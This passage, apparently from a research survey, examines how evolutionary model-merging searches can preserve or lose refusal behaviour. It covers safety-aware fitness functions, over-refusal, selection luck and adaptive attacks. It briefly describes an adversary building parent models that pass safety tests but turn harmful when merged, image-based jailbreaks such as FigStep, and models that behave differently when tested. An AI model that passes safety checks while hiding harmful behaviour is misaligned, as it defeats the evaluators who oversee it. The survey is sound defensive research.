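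*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that an adversary can build parent models that each pass safety tests but give harmful answers once merged.

### Data-flow merges

Akiba and colleagues point out that data-flow merges leave the weights of every layer intact, so the arguments about averaging don't apply to them. A layer's effect on the answer can still change when its input comes from a different parent.

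Models built by stacking layers from different parents can also behave in ways outside their parents' range. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) joined the lower layers of a chat model to the upper layers of its base model, trying every possible switching point. They measured how much the wording varied across ten answers to the same prompt. In many tasks, some of the merges varied their wording more than both parents. When Llama 2 merges wrote stories, this happened at 25 of the 31 switching points. The researchers didn't measure safety, but they warn that the merges may lose some of the chat model's safety behaviour because the upper layers come from the base model.

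No published safety test appears to cover a data-flow merge found by search, or one that repeats or reorders layers. The closest evidence is in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, where Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, keeping every part at its original depth. They chose the parts by hand or with a step-by-step search that selected for refusals, so none of the hybrids came from a capability-only search.

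Their main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For the largest test, they selected 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, along with 100 harmless prompts filtered in a similar way. The table shows how many prompts the hybrids refused.

| Parts copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
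|---|---|---|
| First five, middle five or last five layers | 8 each | 0 each |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward weights | 61 | 33 |

The attention weights move information between tokens, and the feed-forward weights process each token separately. The feed-forward weights accounted for most of the refusal, but also for most of the over-refusal.

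The two half-network hybrids refused at most 68 different prompts between them, so at least 32 prompts were refused only when the model had safety-trained layers in both halves of the network. A layer search could separate layers that produce some refusals only together, and a mathematics score might not reveal the loss.

Adding more of the safety-trained model sometimes made the merged model refuse fewer harmful prompts. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into seven blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, choosing at each step the block that raised refusals most. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. The last block also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 23 to 33. The drop in harmful-prompt refusals is small, and picking the best block at each step favours lucky results. But in five of six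 smaller searches, which covered two pairs of models, adding a block also lowered refusals at some step. In one of them, refusals fell from 8 to 4 out of 30.

These experiments can't test the range or floor claims. The researchers kept only prompts on which the two parents disagreed, so one parent scored 100% and the other 0%, and no hybrid could fall outside that range. Testing whether stacking layers creates new failures would require harmful prompts that both parents refuse. The results also don't show how often the hybrids would refuse ordinary harmful requests.

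The layers that mattered most for refusal differed between models. Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusal after harmless fine-tuning to the last layers, and in the DeepSeek pair the second half of the network did restore more refusal than the first. In a pair based on Llama-3.1-8B, the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets of 30 prompts, while the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. A merge that keeps the upper layers of a safe parent could therefore preserve much of the parent's refusal in one model family and almost none in another.

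## Adding safety to the fitness function

The most direct protection is to measure the safety of every candidate during the search, because a merge's safety can't be reliably predicted from its parents' safety scores or from the layers it keeps. Each merge then has a capability score and a safety score, so the search needs a rule for comparing two merges when one is more capable and the other is safer.

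### Weighted sum, threshold and Pareto front

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × capability + w × safety

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much safety counts toward the score. CMA-ES can use this score without modification because it only needs the score to rank the candidates.

A threshold rule picks the most capable merge whose safety is at least T. A softer version subtracts a penalty for every point below the threshold:

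score = capability − k × max(0, T − safety)

A Pareto front keeps the two scores separate. It consists of the merges for which no other merge scores higher on one and at least as high on the other, and the developer chooses among them.

The table shows three invented candidates, with w at 0.3 and T at 85.

| Candidate | Medical score | Safety score | Weighted sum | Meets the threshold? | On the Pareto front? |
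|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 74 | 88 | 78.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 70 | 98 | 78.4 | Yes | Yes |

The weighted sum picks candidate 1. The threshold rules out candidate 1 and picks candidate 2, the more capable of the other two. All three are on the Pareto front, where a developer can see that candidate 3 scores 4 points lower than candidate 2 on the medical measure but 10 points higher on safety, and may well choose candidate 3.

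With a weighted sum, a small change in the weight w can abruptly change the result. Candidate 1 wins at w = 0.35 and candidate 3 wins at w = 0.36, which raises the winner's safety from 80 to 98. No weight picks candidate 2, because it lies slightly below the straight line between the other two.

A penalty has to be large enough to change which candidate wins. With k at 1, candidate 1 loses 5 points and still wins with 75. With k at 2, it drops to 70 and candidate 2 wins. A strict threshold gives CMA-ES no ranking to learn from if every candidate in an early round fails it, whereas a penalty still favours the candidates that come closest to passing.

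### The safety-aware searches of 2024

Hammoud and colleagues used a weighted sum in the safety-aware half of their study. They kept the parents, merge methods and specialist questions from their capability-only searches, and added a set of harmful questions with refusals.

The researchers used an uncensored chat model called Dolphin to write the harmful questions, because a safe model might have refused. The questions covered 14 topics, including fraud, hate speech and self-harm. Every parent then answered every question, and Llama Guard 2 picked out the safe answers. For each question, the researchers chose one safe answer at random as the refusal the merge should reproduce. They discarded any question that no parent answered safely. The final set had 1,000 questions, as many as the specialist set.

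The search looked for the recipe with the lowest combined loss:

combined loss = loss on the refusals + α × loss on the specialists' answers

Both losses are low when the merge gives a high probability to the recorded answer. The combined loss is the refusal loss plus α times the specialist loss. Suppose one merge has a refusal loss of 0.4 and a specialist loss of 1.0, while another has 0.9 and 0.6. With α at 0.3, the combined losses are 0.70 and 1.08, so the first merge is preferred. With α at 2, they are 2.4 and 2.1, so the second is preferred. The main experiments used an α of 0.3.

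The table compares the two kinds of evolutionary search. For the merges with three parents, the accuracy columns give ARC first and WinoGrande second.

| Parents | Merge method | Alignment, capability-only | Alignment, safety-aware | Accuracy, capability-only | Accuracy, safety-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 61.6 | 78.1 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | DARE-TIES | 60.6 | 78.3 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
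| Mistral, MAmmoTH | SLERP | 71.9 | 77.6 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 79.8 | 96.0 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | DARE-TIES | 80.1 | 96.1 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | SLERP | 86.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | TIES | 49.1 | 76.6 | 56.2 / 73.2 | 59.6 / 75.2 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | DARE-TIES | 48.3 | 81.1 | 57.0 / 74.0 | 59.6 / 73.7 |

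The alignment score rose in all eight comparisons, by about 5 to 33 points. For the TIES merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM, unsafe answers to the 1,733 test prompts fell from about 350 to about 70. The only decrease in accuracy was 0.3 points on WinoGrande, for one of the three-parent merges.

The largest gains probably overstate the benefit of scoring safety, because the capability-only searches had found unusually poor recipes. The safety-aware merges scored between 0.1 and 8.4 points higher on alignment than the grid search merges. The fairest comparison uses benchmark questions instead of model-written ones. With those questions, the capability-only TIES merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM scored 89.7 on alignment and the safety-aware one scored 96.2, and both had an accuracy of 73.8. The safety examples therefore added 6.5 points, compared with 16.2 in the original comparison. The smaller gain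 still cuts unsafe answers from about 180 to about 65.

Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the extra examples make the search more stable and lead it to better coefficients. Alternatively, the capability-only search may have moved the merge too far towards the specialist, and the refusals may have pulled it back towards the chat model, helping with both goals. This second explanation fits the result with α at 0, where the merge's biomedical accuracy remained competitive even though the search used none of the specialist's answers.

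Adding safety to the fitness function did not make the merges as safe as their safest parent. The Llama merges made with TIES and DARE-TIES came within 2 points of Llama's safety score of 97.9, but the merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH stayed at least 13 points below Mistral's 91.5.

The researchers also added the safety examples to LM-Cocktail, but its alignment scores rose by only 1.5 to 3 points. With three parent models, it scored 65.3, compared with 76.6 and 81.1 for the evolutionary searches. LM-Cocktail never tests a merged model, so it can't detect when a particular combination refuses fewer harmful requests.

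### How the settings changed the result

Hammoud and colleagues varied three settings of the TIES search on Llama and OpenBioLLM. The standard search had an α of 0.3, 100 steps and 1,000 questions of each kind.

| Setting | Alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| α of 1 | 88.9 | 73.4 |
| 50 steps | 95.7 | 73.2 |
| 200 steps | 97.3 | 72.2 |
| 300 steps | 96.3 | 72.8 |
| 200 questions of each kind | 95.6 | 73.7 |
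| 500 questions of each kind | 93.0 | 73.8 |

Results varied little when α, the weight given to the specialist's answers, was 0.5 or lower. Raising it to 1 lowered alignment by 7 points without improving accuracy. Even though an α of 1 weights the two losses equally, the specialist loss will dominate the ranking if it varies more across recipes than the safety loss.

According to Hammoud and colleagues, longer searches improve alignment but reduce accuracy, perhaps because refusal takes more steps to transfer. The evidence for this is weak. Alignment peaked at 200 steps and then fell, while accuracy partly recovered. Each setting was run only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance in the search.

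The number of questions had no consistent effect either. A search with 200 refusals did almost as well as one with 1,000, and the search with 500 did worst. The dip at 500 suggests that repeated searches could differ by about 3 points. The results suggest that a few hundred refusals may be enough to guide a search over a handful of coefficients. Each search took about 45 minutes on four A100 processors, which is modest for a company but considerable for a hobbyist.

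The method needs at least one parent that refuses harmful requests. Without one, the researchers would have no refusals to collect, and the search would have no safe model to draw on. Hammoud and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend testing every parent before merging.

Having a safe parent does not guarantee a safe merge. The researchers also tested a public merge of seven Mistral-based models, built with DARE. People had downloaded the merge more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Three of its parents had alignment scores above 91, and the least safe parent scored 61.8, but the merge scored 53.0.

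### Searching over a safety vector

If every specialist has lost some safety, a developer can add a separate task vector for safety. Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Forgotten Shield* on medical models that read both text and images. Their main example was Lingshu-7B, a medical version of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lingshu gave safe answers to only 47.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

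To find the safety vector, the researchers deliberately trained an unsafe version of Qwen on a small set of harmful examples:

safety vector = Qwen's weights − unsafe version's weights

medical vector = Lingshu's weights − Qwen's weights

They then removed the part of the safety vector that lay along the medical vector. With s for the safety vector and m for the medical one, the formula is

adjusted safety vector = s − (s·m ÷ m·m) × m

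In the two-weight example from earlier sections, the safety vector s is (0.4, −0.1) and the medical vector m is (−0.2, 0.5). The product s·m is −0.13 and m·m is 0.29, so the adjusted safety vector is about (0.31, 0.12). The original vector lowered the second weight, which medical training had raised. The adjusted vector is perpendicular to m, so adding it no longer moves the weights backwards along m. It can still change medical answers, because a model's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

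After scaling both vectors to the same length, Zhao and colleagues used CMA-ES to set the coefficients a and b:

merged weights = Qwen's weights + a × safety vector + b × medical vector

The fitness function was a weighted sum of medical accuracy and the share of safe answers. The search set one a and one b for the whole model in the global version, and a separate pair for each layer in the layer-wise version.

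The table shows Lingshu's results in percent. The averages give equal weight to each of the 15 safety tests and eight medical tests in the study. VQA-RAD consists of questions about medical images. Resta is an existing method that adds a safety vector without searching for the best coefficients.

| Model | HarmBench, safe answers | VQA-RAD, accuracy | Average of safety tests | Average of medical tests |
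|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lingshu | 47.5 | 67.4 | 53.1 | 61.6 |
| Resta | 99.8 | 61.4 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| Random coefficients, mean of three merges | 63.1 | 59.9 | 86.3 | 51.0 |
| Search with global coefficients | 90.5 | 66.3 | 90.4 | 60.6 |
| Search with layer-wise coefficients | 100.0 | 58.1 | 98.0 | 59.2 |

The global search recovered most of the missing safety while lowering medical accuracy by about one point. It also helped against FigStep, an attack that hides a harmful request in an image of text. Lingshu's share of safe answers to HarmBench requests in that format rose from 23.8% to 96.8%. For a second medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, the share of safe answers to plain HarmBench requests rose from 29.5% to 89.5%.

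The layer-wise search produced a safer model than the global search, but a less accurate one on average. VQA-RAD accounts for about three quarters of the difference in average medical accuracy. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the layer-wise model was slightly more accurate, at 64.2% compared with 62.2%. A hospital might therefore prefer the global version for reading scans, and the layer-wise version if it only needed answers to written questions. Models with perfect scores on harmful requests should also be checked for refusing harmless ones.

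As a control, Zhao and colleagues built merges from three sets of coefficients from the first round of CMA-ES, before the search had adjusted its sampling. These random merges were already much safer than Lingshu, and on four of the seven medical safety tests they did better on average than the merge from the global search. But they were erratic. On one Chinese medical exam, their mean accuracy was 44.0% with a standard deviation of 27 points, while the searched merge scored 74.6%.

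So most of the safety gain came from adding the safety vector, and the search mainly found coefficients that preserved medical skill. The result supports searching with both scores, but the 2024 study gives stronger evidence about the effect of the fitness function itself. Isolating that effect would require searching over the same two vectors with medical accuracy as the only score. That search might keep some of the safety vector by chance or set the vector's coefficient close to zero.

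### How much weight safety needs

In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) provide some evidence on how the weight given to safety changes the winning recipe. They merged eight specialist models based on Gemma-2-9B and eight based on Llama-3.1-8B. Each group had two models for instruction following, two for mathematics, two for code, one for translation and one for safety. The target was the average score on five skills, with safety measured as the share of HarmBench requests that the merge refused.

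SLIM builds only 36 merges for each group. It tests every parent alone and every equal mix of two parents, then fits a formula to the scores and uses it to predict the best mixture. With M for a measured score and c for a coefficient, the prediction is

predicted score = Σ cᵢ(2cᵢ − 1) × Mᵢ + Σ 4cᵢcⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

The first sum covers the single parents, and the second covers the pairs. The mixing coefficients are never negative and add up to one. For example, if two parents score 50 and 60 and their equal mix scores 65, a mix with coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75 has a predicted score of −0.125 × 50 + 0.375 × 60 + 0.75 × 65 = 65.

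In an appendix, Jeong and colleagues changed the weight w on safety:

score = (instruction + mathematics + code + translation + w × safety) ÷ (4 + w)

Safety makes up a fifth of the score at a weight of 1 and a ninth at a weight of 0.5. The table shows the safety specialist's coefficient in the best predicted recipe.

| Weight on safety | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
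| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Llama, halving the weight removed the safety specialist completely. The change was even more sudden when the researchers considered only the 36 merges they had built. The best of these switched from a mix of the official chat model and the safety specialist to a mix of two instruction models once the weight fell below about 0.88. The Gemma recipe was more stable and kept some of the safety specialist until the weight reached zero.

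These are predictions, since Jeong and colleagues didn't build new merges for the lower weights. The formula was also less accurate for safety than for the average. For the Gemma recipe selected with the formula, the predicted refusal rate was 96.0% and the measured rate was 84.4%. The exact weights at which the safety specialist disappears are therefore uncertain.

Dropping the safety specialist wouldn't remove all refusals, because the official chat model among the parents also refuses harmful requests. For Gemma, the recipe with zero weight on safety is close to an equal mix of the two instruction models, which the researchers built. That mix refused 69.7% of the HarmBench requests and scored 72.3% on following instructions, compared with 84.1% and 61.0% for the recipe chosen with full weight on safety. Ignoring safety would probably have lowered the refusal rate by about 14 percentage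 points in this case. The drop would have been larger if the chat model weren't also useful for instruction following.

The study also ran CMA-ES on the same average of five skills, three times for each group of parents. The best Llama merge after the first ten candidates refused 60.9% of the HarmBench requests on average. After 200 candidates, the best refused 90.8%, and scores for instructions, mathematics and code had also risen. The Gemma merges reached 94.3%. Both final rates were higher than any parent's, but the merges refused far fewer requests on a safety test that the search had not used. The study had no matching search that left safety out, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from including safety in the score.

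### Penalizing any skill that gets worse

In any weighted sum of capability and safety, a large gain in capability can outweigh a loss in safety. In *CABS+*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a fitness function that makes this much harder. They designed it for ordinary tasks, where they had noticed that searches often improved some skills by sacrificing others.

Before the search begins, the method measures the loss on each task for a merge with every coefficient set to 1. It then compares each candidate with this baseline:

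change = (candidate's loss − baseline loss) ÷ baseline loss

The method multiplies any increase in a task's loss by 100 and leaves any decrease unchanged. The search adds up the results for all tasks and looks for the lowest total.

A developer could include refusals as one of the tasks. Suppose one merge lowers the medical loss by 30% and raises the refusal loss by 1%. Its total is −0.30 + 100 × 0.01 = 0.70. Another merge lowers the medical loss by 2% and leaves the refusal loss unchanged, for a total of −0.02. The second merge ranks higher because its total is lower, although the first would rank higher under a plain sum of the changes. The rule works almost like a strict threshold, but it still ranks the candidates when all of them do worse than the baseline.

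The safety of the resulting merge depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the merge with all coefficients at 1 has already lost most of its tendency to refuse, the penalty preserves only what remains. For example, if the chat model has a refusal loss of 0.3 and the baseline merge has a loss of 0.8, a candidate with a loss of 0.79 counts as an improvement. If the developer instead used the chat model as the baseline for refusals, most merges would get a penalty, and the search would lose a lot of capability for a small gain in refusal.

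Liu and colleagues tested the method on merges of two models based on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using CMA-ES with six candidates per round and at most 50 rounds. The average score on six benchmarks was 45.1, compared with 42.7 for their earlier grid-search method. Scores on two of the benchmarks still fell, by less than a point each. The penalty applies only to the loss on the examples used in the search, so benchmark scores can fall despite it. None of the language-model benchmarks tested whether the merges refused harmful requests, so it is still a reasonable guess that the penalty helps with safety.

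### Searching for a whole front

A Pareto search doesn't need a weight or penalty set in advance. NSGA-II, which MERGE³ can use, starts with a population of recipes and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering them. It then sorts the old and new recipes together into fronts. The first front contains the recipes that no other recipe dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, forms the second front the same way from the rest, and repeats until it has sorted every recipe.

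The next generation takes whole fronts in order until one of them no longer fits. From that front, the algorithm keeps the recipes that differ most from their neighbours, using a measure called crowding distance:

crowding distance = Σ (gap between the neighbours on either side ÷ range of scores in the front)

The sum has one term for each objective, and the recipes at the two ends always stay. Suppose a fourth candidate, with a medical score of 78 and a safety score of 81, joins the three from the start of this section. Its neighbours are candidates 1 and 2, so its crowding distance is 6/10 + 8/18, or about 1.04. Candidate 2 now has a distance of 8/10 + 17/18, or about 1.74. If only three places are left, the fourth candidate drops out because its scores are close to candidate 1's.

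This rule is useful for safety because a very safe recipe can survive even if it is one of the least capable. Before deciding, the developer sees how much capability is lost for each gain in safety. However, part of the search is used on recipes that nobody would choose, such as one that produces a model that refuses everything.

MERGE³ used its objectives for task skills, so it doesn't show how NSGA-II would handle safety. In the closest example, Jeong and colleagues ran a later algorithm, NSGA-III, with safety as one of five objectives. With that many objectives, few recipes dominate each other, and NSGA-III spreads its choices across a large front better than NSGA-II does. The researchers measured up to 135 merges, fitted a separate formula for each skill, and ran the algorithm on the scores those formulas predicted.

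They then chose the recipe on the front with the highest predicted average. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum, because the recipe with the highest average overall is always on the front. With 135 measured merges, models built from the chosen recipes refused an average of 87.1% of HarmBench requests for Gemma and 81.7% for Llama over three runs. The experiment shows that a Pareto search can include a safety score, but it doesn't test whether developers make better choices when they can see the whole front.

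### Merge weights chosen by hand at Cohere

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, used human judgment to balance the scores of a large commercial model. *Command A*, its 2025 technical report, describes merging several specialist models, including one for safety. Cohere's researchers searched for the merge weights by hand, and about 500 metrics informed the final model.

This process resembles choosing from a Pareto front, because people compare candidates on many scores and decide which losses to accept. They can reject a merge for one serious safety failure that would barely change an average over hundreds of metrics. If 10 of 500 equally weighted metrics measured safety, a 20-point drop on all ten would lower the average by only 0.4 points. But another team can't easily repeat these human judgments, and nobody can manually test the hundreds of recipes that an evolutionary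 search tries. Cohere also trained the model further after merging, so the merge weights alone don't explain the released model's safety.

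## When a high safety score misleads the search

A search that scores merges on safety selects for anything that raises the score. A merge can score higher by refusing dangerous requests more reliably, but also by refusing nearly everything or by happening to do well on the test prompts. Goodhart's law applies more directly here than to a capability-only search, because the developer uses the score as a stand-in for safety.

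### Refusing harmless requests

Most safety scores count only the answers to harmful requests, so a merge that refuses everything scores 100%. Including a capability score in the same fitness function helps somewhat, since a refused mathematics question counts as wrong. But benchmark questions rarely resemble the borderline requests that an overcautious model refuses. For example, a merge could pass a medical exam and still refuse to tell a nurse which painkillers are dangerous to combine.

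Existing chat models show this trade-off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety tests. Models that did better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The correlations could be weaker or stronger among merges of the same few parents, but they suggest that a search rewarding only HarmBench refusals will often increase over-refusal. AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, did not show the same trade-off, so the trade-off depends on the choice of prompts.

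Jeong and colleagues measured over-refusal in merges that their searches had already chosen. They used WildGuardTest, a set of prompts that the searches had not seen, and calculated a balanced score:

balanced score = (R_h + 100 − R_b) ÷ 2

R_h is the percentage of 749 harmful prompts that the merge refuses, and R_b is the percentage of 940 harmless prompts that it refuses. A merge that refuses everything scores (100 + 100 − 100) ÷ 2 = 50, and one that answers everything also scores 50. To score well above 50, a merge must refuse a much larger percentage of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones.

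The table shows four of the results. All but the SLIM row are averages over three runs.

| Parents and search method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, formula fitted to 36 random merges | 66.6% | 19.3% | 73.6 |
| Gemma, Bayesian optimization | 58.0% | 4.5% | 76.8 |
| Llama, SLIM | 75.6% | 16.3% | 79.6 |
| Llama, CMA-ES with 200 candidates | 52.6% | 3.3% | 74.6 |

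Jeong and colleagues compared eleven methods. For Gemma, the method with the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts had one of the lowest balanced scores. The Llama merge found by SLIM refused more harmless prompts than the average merge from any other method. It refused 11.5% of plain harmless prompts and 21.5% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

The researchers then recalculated each merge's average over five skills, using the balanced score instead of the plain refusal rate. For Llama, SLIM fell from first place to second, and CMA-ES with 200 candidates rose from third to first. For Gemma, SLIM stayed fourth.

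The balanced score puts CMA-ES ahead of SLIM mainly because it divides R_h by two, which halves the reward for refusing harmful prompts. SLIM led CMA-ES by 1.6 points on the original average, where its 23-point lead on harmful prompts was worth 4.6 points. Halving that contribution would put CMA-ES ahead by 0.7 points even if both merges had refused equally many harmless prompts. The difference in over-refusal adds another 1.3 points to CMA-ES's lead. A developer who puts the balanced score into a fitness function should therefore consider doubling its weight, or refusing harmful prompts will count for less in the search than before. Jeong and colleagues applied the score only to finished merges, so nobody knows yet how well a search guided by it would work.

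The medical study by Zhao and colleagues reports near-perfect safety scores but no separate refusal rate on harmless requests. Each safety score is 100% minus the attack success rate. Accuracy on the eight medical tests held up fairly well, which rules out a model that refuses everything, but exam questions are a weak test of overcaution. The layer-wise merge scored at least 98% on 14 of the 15 safety tests and 76% on the other, CARES. Zhao and colleagues say CARES also addresses over-refusal, but they give a single score for it, so the cause of the lower result is unclear. They could settle the question by giving the merges harmless medical requests that mention drugs, poisons or self-harm and counting the refusals.

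A merge can also keep a high refusal rate after it has stopped working. Jeong and colleagues multiplied all the coefficients in SLIM's Llama recipe by the same factor. At a factor of 3, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 0.9% in mathematics and from 57.2% to zero in coding, while the refusal rate on HarmBench stayed at about 81%. An acceptance rule based only on refusals would have accepted this model. The average over all five skills fell from 56.7 to 23.0, so an ordinary capability score is enough to detect the problem.

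### The luck of the best candidate

Testing many candidates on a limited number of prompts makes the winner look safer than it is. Suppose that 100 candidates all answer safely 95% of the time, and that the search tests each of them on 200 prompts. An average candidate gives 10 unsafe answers, but some give fewer by luck. The chance that one candidate gives k or fewer is

F(k) = Σ C(200, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k

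where C(200, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of 200. The chance that none of the 100 candidates does so well is (1 − F(k))¹⁰⁰.

| k | One candidate gives k or fewer unsafe answers | None of the 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 0.90% | 40.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 0.2% |

The last column is the chance that even the best candidate gives more than k unsafe answers. These chances add up to the best candidate's expected number of unsafe answers, about 3.2. The best candidate therefore appears to answer safely about 98.4% of the time. Its true rate of unsafe answers is 5%, about three times the 1.6% measured in the search.

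On 200 new prompts, the same model's expected score is 95%. The search chose it partly because it got lucky on the first 200 prompts, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones. With 1,000 new prompts, the standard error would be 0.7 points, small enough to tell 95% from 98.4%. Only the winner needs this longer test. If a developer retests several finalists and picks the best again, the chosen model's score will again be too high on average, though by less.

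A longer test during the search also helps. With 2,000 prompts per candidate, the best measured score among the 100 would be about 96.2%. This calculation assumes that the chance errors in the candidates' scores are independent, but merges of the same parents probably fail on many of the same prompts, so the effect is smaller. Real candidates also differ in safety. If their true rates vary about as much as the chance errors do, roughly half of the winner's lead is real, and a measured 98.4% in a group averaging 95% suggests a true rate near 96.7%.

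Luck can decide whether the top-scoring merge contains a safety specialist. Among the 36 Gemma merges that Jeong and colleagues built for SLIM, an equal mix of two instruction models had the best average, 65.3. A mix of the official chat model and the safety specialist scored 65.2. The researchers simulated 1,000 other versions of the benchmarks by drawing questions at random from the existing ones. In 41% of these versions, the best merge switched from the first pair to the second.

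Ideally, fresh prompts should also come from a different source. In the same study, the Llama merges that CMA-ES found after 200 candidates refused 90% of HarmBench requests, which the search had used, but only 53% of the harmful WildGuardTest prompts. SLIM's merge refused 80% of the HarmBench requests and 76% of the WildGuardTest prompts. Nearly half of the WildGuardTest prompts contain disguised requests, which makes the test harder, but both kinds of merge received the same prompts. A developer who saw only the HarmBench results would have chosen CMA-ES over SLIM, even though its merges refused fewer of the WildGuardTest prompts.

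Repeated selection on the same questions probably isn't the main cause, since CMA-ES merges already had a gap of 79% to 47% after 36 candidates. When the researchers forced the coefficients to add up to one, the gap almost disappeared, at 45% and 43%. Larger coefficients seem to have made the merges refuse more HarmBench-style requests but few additional disguised ones. This doesn't explain every case, since the Gemma merges had a large gap with either kind of search.

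### What it costs to score every candidate

Scoring safety adds little computation to a search that already tests several skills. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, each candidate answered about 3,500 prompts, of which 320 were harmful requests. Building and scoring a candidate took seven or eight minutes on one H100 processor. Adding 320 harmless requests would allow the search to measure over-refusal and would increase the number of answers by about 9%.

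The extra computation for safety testing is harder to ignore in a long search that uses a single, quick capability score. Akiba and colleagues tested 1,000 recipes. Testing that many on the 1,733 BeaverTails prompts would require 1.7 million answers, each judged by a classifier. Hammoud and colleagues avoided this during their search by measuring how much probability each merge gave to recorded refusals. This requires no new answers or judge, but it favors merges that are likely to use the wording of those particular refusals.

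Small-sample estimators could reduce the amount of testing needed, but the one in MERGE³ is poorly suited to measuring refusal. Mencattini and colleagues took the difficulty of each question from public leaderboard results and tested their estimates on five benchmarks. The closest to a safety test was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between truthfulness and strictness of refusal, so success on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that the estimator would work for refusal.

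The estimator assumes that a merge's abilities are a weighted mix of its parents' abilities. If the weights are positive and add up to one, the predicted chance of a safe answer to each prompt lies between the parents' lowest and highest chances. The estimator could then never predict a merge like the one Hammoud and colleagues found, which was 16 points less safe than its least safe parent.

Mencattini and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee that if the small-sample score is off by at most ε on average, so is the best small-sample score. The guarantee doesn't hold if the average error is measured separately for each recipe. In the example with 100 candidates, each score is off by about 1.2 points on average, but the best score is off by 3.4. The guarantee needs a limit on the largest error across all the recipes the search covers.

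Other researchers have built short tests specifically for safety. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, point out that most safety prompts reveal little, because nearly every model handles them safely. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Their method picks each next prompt according to how much it should reveal about the model:

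information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the chance that the model answers the prompt safely, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. When a is 1, a prompt with a 50% chance of a safe answer gives 0.25 units of information, and one with a 99% chance gives 0.0099. It therefore takes about 25 of the 99% prompts to learn as much as from one 50% prompt.

This approach needed at least 80% fewer answers than the full tests on every benchmark where it closely reproduced their ranking of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks.

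Neither study tried the short tests inside a merge search, which would be a harder setting. The methods select informative prompts using the answers of dozens of existing models, and a merge may fail in ways that none of those models did. Candidates in a search also resemble each other more than models from different developers do, so ranking them requires more precision. And a search that scores every candidate on the same ten prompts could find recipes that handle only those prompts well.

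The choice of prompts depends partly on luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and chose the 25 HarmBench prompts that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, these prompts kept only 38% of their apparent separating power. A statistical correction raised this to 76%.

Short tests are therefore better for rejecting clearly unsafe candidates than for choosing the winner. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use a statistic that flags models with unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy prompts and passing hard ones. The statistic comes from research on human testing, and they use it to catch models that behave differently when tested. A search could use it to find merges that need the full test.

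### Safe on fixed prompts, weak under adaptive tests

A merge can pass a long, fresh set of fixed prompts and still give harmful answers to someone who keeps trying. *When Skills Meet Safety*, published in August 2026, introduced SkillSafe-Bench to measure this difference. The paper's main experiment covers 120 merges, made by combining each of three chat models with either a harmless mathematics skill or a model trained not to refuse, using four merge methods and five coefficients. The researchers tested all 120 on fixed prompts and a selection with adaptive tests, and later added three more chat models.

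The researchers set every coefficient by hand, so what the results imply for merges found by search is an inference.

The table shows the share of answers that the study's two-classifier rule counts as harmful. The study used the same 50 requests twice, first as fixed prompts and then in an adaptive test. The mathematics merges have a coefficient of 0.6.

| Model | Fixed prompts | Adaptive test |
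|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B with mathematics | 64% | 54% |

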